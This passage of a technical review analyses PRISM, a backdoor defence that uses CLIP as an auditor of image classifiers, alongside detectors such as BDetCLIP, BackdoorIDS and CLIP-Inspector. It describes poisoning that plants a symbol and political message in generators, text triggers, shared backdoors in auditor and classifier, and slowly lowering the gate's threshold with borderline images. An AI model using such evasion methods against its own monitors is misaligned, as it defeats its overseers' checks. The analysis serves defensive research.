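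PRISM beats CGD on WaNet, IAB and CTRL by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 points, which is too little to mean anything if PRISM's rates rest on 90 images each. The largest difference is in CGD's favour, on GCB, which succeeded 4.4% of the time against PRISM and never against CGD. Still, it is impressive that PRISM comes this close without any training data, when CGD had all of it.

Filtering before training also has a more favourable base rate. In a set of 10,000 images with 500 poisoned ones, a filter with the same TPR and FPR as the traffic-sign gate would find about 482 of the 500 and discard about 646 clean images. That is 1.3 false alarms for each hit instead of 700, and discarding a clean training image does little harm. But the 18 or so poisoned images that remain may be enough to plant a weaker backdoor.

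### A task where CLIP barely separates poisoned from clean images

CLIP doesn't detect every kind of poisoning. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) attacked models that generate both pictures and text. They used an image editor to insert an anarchy symbol into ordinary scenes, for example on a bus shelter poster, and paired the edited pictures with prompts containing the word "freedom". When 1% of the training examples were poisoned this way, prompts containing the word produced both the symbol and a matching political message in 57.2% of one model's outputs and 78.8% of another's.

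Braun and colleagues then used CLIP to measure the similarity between the phrase "anarchy symbol" and the training pictures, with and without the symbol. The scores were nearly identical, and they conclude that filtering a large training set with CLIP would not be simple. They show this for example images of a single concept, so the result points to a possible problem but doesn't measure how often CLIP would detect the symbol.

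This is consistent with the PRISM results, because PRISM only has to detect labels that conflict with a picture's main subject, such as "airplane" on a frog, and CLIP is good at recognising main subjects. In the generator's training data, however, the prompts for the poisoned pictures describe the scene reasonably well, so there is no false description to reject. The only sign of the attack is a small added detail, which hardly changes CLIP's embedding of the whole scene.

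For some classifiers, though, the correct label depends on a small detail. An inspection system might sort machine parts into "sound" and "cracked", with a backdoor that forces the label "sound" onto a cracked part. If a hairline crack changes CLIP's embedding as little as the symbol on the poster did, the forced label will receive almost as much support as a correct one. Visual prototypes would not help much, because the two classes would have nearly identical average embeddings.

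## When do the auditor and the classifier fail together?

A forced label gets through when the classifier gives it and the auditor also supports it. Xu and colleagues base PRISM's security on the statistical independence of the two models, which learned from different data. Separate training makes a shared failure less likely, but independence requires that one model's mistake on an image be no evidence that the other model is also wrong about it. This is seldom true, if only because some images are hard for any model.

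In an invented example, one image in ten is blurred. The two models' errors are independent among the clear images and also among the blurred ones:

| Images | Share | Classifier wrong | Auditor wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Blurred | 10% | 15.5% | 55% | 8.5% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.9% |

Multiplying the two overall error rates gives 0.2%. The real joint rate is more than four times as high, although neither model influenced the other. For error rates $p_c$ and $p_a$ with correlation $\rho$, the general formula is

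$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_c\,p_a + \rho\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)\,p_a(1-p_a)}$$

and in this example $\rho$ is only about 0.16. (Some double errors still fail to pass the gate, because the two models may choose different wrong labels.)

If a backdoor trigger fools the classifier nearly every time, $p_c$ is close to 1, the square root is close to zero, and the joint rate is almost exactly $p_a$. The joint rate then depends on how often the auditor supports the target class on images the attacker chose, which its average over ordinary images doesn't measure. With ordinary triggers on CIFAR-10, CLIP chose the target class at most 0.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues also tested several attacks that could raise this rate.

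### Words in the picture

CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and words visible in a picture often match its caption. A written word can therefore pull an image's embedding towards the class it names. Xu and colleagues tested this by placing the word "Plane" in a corner of CIFAR-10 images:

| Trigger | Attack success, CLIP alone | Attack success, PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 1.3% |
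| The word "Plane" | 60.1% | 15.6% |

PRISM's clean accuracy hardly changed (92.3% and 92.2%).

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop from 60.1% to 15.6% to the visual prototypes, and PRISM's fallback rule supports their explanation. When the classifier and the auditor both rank "airplane" first, the output is "airplane" whether or not the gate accepts the label, because PRISM replaces a rejected label with the auditor's top choice. So a strict threshold can't explain the drop. If the trigger fooled the classifier nearly every time (Xu and colleagues don't report the undefended rate), the prototypes must have changed the auditor's top choice on most of the images it had misclassified using text anchors.

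Until the airplane prototype exists, PRISM scores images with text anchors alone, so the attack would presumably succeed about as often as it does against CLIP.

Whether the auditor and the classifier fail together also depends on what the class normally looks like. Few real airplane photographs have the word "Plane" in the corner, so the prototype reflects how airplanes look, not the word. In a classifier of supermarket products, the name on the packet is legitimate evidence and would be part of every prototype, so a false name on another packet might raise both halves of the score.

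This test included only CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL read house numbers far better than CLIP, and a model that reads better may also be easier to mislead with text. That possibility would be worth testing before anyone chooses a generative auditor for its reading ability.

### Triggers that resemble the target class

Xu and colleagues also mixed airplane content into other CIFAR-10 images at different ratios. At a ratio of 0.1 the original picture dominates, and at 0.5 the two contribute equally. The table gives the share of these images that each system labelled "airplane":

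| Blend ratio | Backdoored classifier | With PRISM | Clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 60.9% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 80.1% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 89.5% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| 0.5 | 94.8% | 26.7% | 33.6% |

They argue that ratios of 0.4 and above fall outside backdoor defence, because even a classifier without a backdoor often labels these images "airplane". The images are certainly ambiguous, but at 0.5 the backdoor still adds about 61 percentage points to the clean classifier's rate.

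The clean classifier is a better standard than a cut-off. At every ratio, including the two that Xu and colleagues exclude, the attack succeeded less often with PRISM than it did against the clean classifier. This result is stronger than the one they claim. On average, the gate removed everything the backdoor had added and left no more than the ambiguity that a clean classifier would face.

Their explanation is less convincing. They write that blending towards the target class amplifies the discrepancy that PRISM detects, but the attack success rate against PRISM rises steadily with the blending ratio, as one would expect if airplane content increases the auditor's support for "airplane".

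They also say that PRISM outperformed all the baselines below 0.4, but Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which repairs the classifier, tied with it at 0.1 and did slightly better at 0.3, with an attack success rate of 2.6%. PRISM's main advantage over pruning was clean accuracy, which stayed between 91.6% and 93.0%, while pruning reduced it to between 80.4% and 87.5%.

Resemblance to other classes is much less of a problem. In a separate test, PRISM cut the success rates of attacks that mixed features of different source classes from 85.0% to 0.0% and from 77.7% to 2.2%.

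How much an image must change before it becomes ambiguous depends on the classes. A picture of a frog would need a lot of airplane content before a person hesitated, but a 50 km/h sign differs from a 20 km/h sign by one digit, so a small alteration could leave no correct answer to recover. Whatever the cause of the ambiguity, the best response is probably another photograph or a human check.

### An auditor with a backdoor of its own

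PRISM's threat model assumes a clean VLM. To see what happens without that assumption, Xu and colleagues put a backdoor into CLIP as well as into the CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Backdoor in the auditor | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.2% |
| Different trigger | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Same trigger, different target | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, same target | 93.7% | 100% |

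Clean accuracy is almost the same in all four rows, so a defender watching only accuracy would not notice that the gate had stopped working.

PRISM can mislabel triggered images despite the 0.0% attack success rate. Suppose the shared trigger, added to a picture of a frog, makes the classifier answer "airplane" and the auditor answer "ship". The gate finds no support for "airplane" and rejects it, which is why Xu and colleagues write that such a VLM actively assists the defence. PRISM then outputs the auditor's top choice, "ship". The attack on the classifier has failed, but the image still has a wrong label that an attacker chose. Attack success rate doesn't count this as a failure, but robust accuracy (the share of triggered images labelled correctly) would.

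The same fallback creates a risk that the unprotected classifier didn't have. If an image carries only the auditor's trigger, a clean classifier will label the frog correctly, but the auditor may give "frog" so little support that the gate replaces it with "ship". The visual prototypes might prevent some of these replacements, but Xu and colleagues report no test of images that carry only the auditor's trigger. Sending rejected images to a person would avoid this problem, because a compromised auditor could then raise false alarms but couldn't choose the final label.

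### Is a shared backdoor realistic?

Xu and colleagues argue that the 100% case requires more than any existing backdoor attack, because an attacker would have to coordinate the compromise of two separate supply chains, one of them for a widely audited foundation model. This argument is reasonable for a defender who downloads CLIP from its official source to check a classifier that somebody trained from scratch.

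Such an attack is technically feasible. Xu and colleagues planted the same backdoor in a classifier and in QuiltNet, the tissue specialist, to test their own chain of auditors. Backdoors in CLIP-type models can also be hard to remove. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a backdoor that kept an attack success rate above 99.9% under nineteen defences, with a poisoning rate of 0.3%. If the same rate were necessary for the original training data of PRISM's default auditor, an attacker would have to poison about six million of its two billion pairs, which would be a huge undertaking.

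Releasing a compromised copy is much easier. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *BackdoorIDS* that most users rely on third-party encoders of uncertain origin because large encoders are expensive to train. A defender who picks a fine-tuned CLIP from a public repository because it suits the field does the same.

The argument from two supply chains also assumes that the classifier and the auditor come from separate sources. Many image classifiers start from a public pretrained encoder, and CLIP is a popular choice. Suppose a company builds its classifier on a compromised CLIP encoder and then uses the same encoder as its auditor. The trigger moves an image's embedding towards one concept, say "airplane". The classifier makes its prediction from that embedding, and the auditor compares the same embedding with its text anchors, so both are likely to output "airplane". One compromised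 file would then give both models the same trigger and target, without an attacker having to coordinate two attacks.

So the claim holds for some deployments but not others. A defender can often tell whether it holds for theirs by tracing where both models' weights came from, but it's harder to know whether two differently named models learned from the same poisoned web pages.

The claim that the official CLIP models are "widely audited" also needs some evidence. Many people have used them, but mostly on clean images, on which a backdoored model behaves normally.

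### Manipulating the stream of images

PRISM learns from the images it receives, so an attacker who can submit many images might change the auditor without touching its weights. Xu and colleagues tested three such attacks. In the flooding test, more than 90% of the images carried a trigger. In the periodic test, clean and triggered images arrived in alternating waves, and in the mixed test, triggered images arrived from the start. The attack success rate stayed below 20% in all three tests, and clean accuracy fell by less than five points. In another test, triggered images outnumbered clean ones fifty to one, and about 12% of the triggered images succeeded.

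These rates are low for such extreme conditions but high compared with PRISM's usual 0.8%. If 9,000 of 10,000 images carry a trigger, a 12% success rate means the attack succeeds on 1,080 of them. Flooding would be easy to notice, though, because the rejection rate for the target class would jump.

They also tested a poisoned start, in which every image in the first batch carried a trigger. Here are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 when half of the stream was triggered:

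| Attack | Clean first batch | Poisoned first batch |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Blend | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| LC | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| WaNet | 1.1% | 2.9% |

The poisoned start added at most 2.9 points. For Blend, the number of triggered images in the rest of the stream mattered more. With only 10% triggered, the attack never succeeded after either kind of start.

This result also helps answer the open question of whether PRISM filters its first batch. If 256 unfiltered triggered images had set the airplane threshold, their low scores would have counted as normal, and the gate would have accepted most later triggered images. It rejected about nine in ten or more, so some kind of filter was probably active from the start.

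Xu and colleagues explain that the text anchors protect the system at this stage because the anchors don't support the target class. The word "Plane" weakens this protection. The researchers tested written words and a poisoned start separately, so the 10.9% result may not hold for a trigger that makes the text anchors support the target class.

Selective updating defeats the flood because images that the gate rejects change nothing. A slower attacker could succeed without a flood by submitting images that the gate only just accepts. Each one lowers the class's average score and widens its spread, which lowers the next threshold.

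An idealised calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose the scores of correct labels follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a share $f$ of all accepted images always lies exactly at the threshold. If the system keeps recomputing a threshold two standard deviations below the mean, it settles at

$$\tau = -\frac{2}{\sqrt{1-5f}}$$

The threshold settles at −2.3 when $f$ is 5%, −2.8 at 10% and −4 at 15%. At 20% it never settles and keeps falling, because up to a fifth of a distribution's values can lie two standard deviations below its mean. A rule based on two standard deviations therefore can't exclude a group that large.

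PRISM's skewness correction worsens the problem, because images at the threshold lengthen the lower tail, which causes the correction to lower the threshold. With the correction, the threshold already falls without limit at 10%.

In practice it would fall more slowly, because PRISM's cumulative statistics also include all earlier images. The calculation also leaves out the upward drift from rejecting correct labels with low scores. Rare classes would have the least protection. A stream of 10,000 German traffic signs contains about 54 genuine 20 km/h signs, so six narrowly accepted images would make up a tenth of that class.

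None of the reported stream tests used images adjusted to the threshold in this way, so the figures below 20% don't cover a patient attacker. Without needing labelled images, a defender could keep a copy of each class's early threshold and raise an alarm if the current one falls far below it, or limit how much one sender can contribute to the averages.

### Checking the auditor

If the auditor may have a backdoor, a defender can inspect the auditor itself or the images it receives. BDetCLIP (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) and BackdoorIDS (Huang and colleagues) inspect each image. *CLIP-Inspector* describes a method that inspects the whole model before anyone uses it.

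| Method | Access needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | Embeddings from both encoders, and the class names | Average AUROC of 0.946 to 0.975 on ImageNet |
| BackdoorIDS | Image embeddings only | Caught 93% to 97% of triggered images on CLIP-type encoders, with 24% to 28% false alarms |
| CLIP-Inspector | All model weights, 1,000 unlabelled images and a list of classes | Judged 47 of 50 models correctly |

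AUROC is the chance that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

#### BDetCLIP

BDetCLIP changes the text and measures how strongly the image's scores respond. GPT-4 writes several accurate descriptions of each class, and also a random sentence that BDetCLIP adds after the class name, such as one about sunlight on a city street after "a photo of a goldfish". For an image embedding $z$, the score is

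$$\Omega = \sum_j \big[\cos(z, d_j) - \cos(z, r_j)\big]$$

where $d_j$ is the average embedding of the accurate descriptions of class $j$ and $r_j$ is the embedding of the text with the random sentence. A clean image matches accurate descriptions noticeably better, so its total is fairly large. In a backdoored CLIP, the trigger largely determines the embedding of a triggered image. That embedding has little to do with fins or scales, so changing the text makes less difference. BDetCLIP flags images with a low $\Omega$.

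BDetCLIP checked 50,000 images in just over three minutes, while TeCo, which applies many distortions to each image, took more than ten hours. However, BDetCLIP's AUROC was only 0.694 against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP. STRIP, an older method that does badly on most other attacks, reached 0.794. After another method partially repaired the model, BDetCLIP's AUROC rose to 0.909, although the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time when no detector was used. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (Niu, He and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents the method; the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

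#### BackdoorIDS

BackdoorIDS hides more and more of an image, one small square at a time in random order, and computes an embedding at each step. The embedding of a clean image changes gradually. The embedding of a triggered image barely changes while enough of the trigger remains visible, then jumps once the masking disables the trigger. BackdoorIDS then clusters the embeddings, using the distances among the first five to decide how close two must be to belong together. If the embeddings form more than one cluster, it flags the image.

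This worked much better than BDetCLIP against BadCLIP, in separate tests. The method flagged 93.1% and 95.8% of all triggered images for two versions of CLIP, and 97.0% for a different attack on the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5.

False alarms are the difficulty, occurring on 28.4%, 25.8% and 23.8% of clean images. If one image in 10,000 carried a trigger, these rates would mean at least 2,300 false alarms for each triggered image, though Huang and colleagues describe the false positive rate as low. When every flagged image is counted as an error, the clean accuracy of the two CLIP classifiers falls from 57.5% to 42.5% and from 61.4% to 46.9%. Other settings gave fewer false alarms but detected fewer triggered images. Detection also failed completely for one of the CLIP models on heavily JPEG-compressed images.

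PRISM and the two image-level methods, BDetCLIP and BackdoorIDS, complement each other. PRISM catches triggers that don't affect the auditor, while the other two look for triggers that do, including the shared trigger that gave a 100% attack success rate. A combined system would have to refuse a flagged image or send it to a person, because falling back on the classifier's label would let the shared trigger succeed.

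#### CLIP-Inspector

CLIP-Inspector searches for the trigger by using the model's gradients to find, for each class, a faint pattern that pushes 1,000 unrelated images towards that class. The search is about equally hard for every class in a clean model, but in a backdoored one it tends to find an effective pattern quickly for the target class. The method combines the pattern's success rate and the difficulty of the search into one score per class, and flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the average. A scan of 50 classes takes less than an hour on an A100.

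The main tests in *CLIP-Inspector* used CLIP models with a small added network that adapts the text prompts to each image. The backdoor was in that network, and both encoders were untouched. The paper reports 94% accuracy on 40 backdoored and 10 clean models, with two missed backdoors and one false alarm. The method also found backdoors in the image encoder, which is the more relevant case for PRISM's default auditor, but that test covered only three trigger patterns.

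The search still detected backdoors designed to evade it by responding only to the exact trigger, and this design made the backdoors less reliable. The search can also help repair the classifier. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed pattern reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1% with no loss of average accuracy, though it requires labelled data.

All three errors came from datasets of aircraft models, textures and satellite images, whose classes are hard to separate. General VLMs are also poor auditors on such images, so the check is least reliable where a defender is most likely to want a specialist model from a third party.

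The scoring rule also causes a problem when the class list is short. Among $n$ values, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the average. The LC25000 tissue dataset has five classes, so the highest possible score is 2, reached only if the other four classes have identical scores. With the default threshold, CLIP-Inspector would therefore almost never flag a backdoor in a model for those five classes, however obvious it was. A defender could lower the threshold, or raise the maximum possible score by adding unrelated class names to the list.
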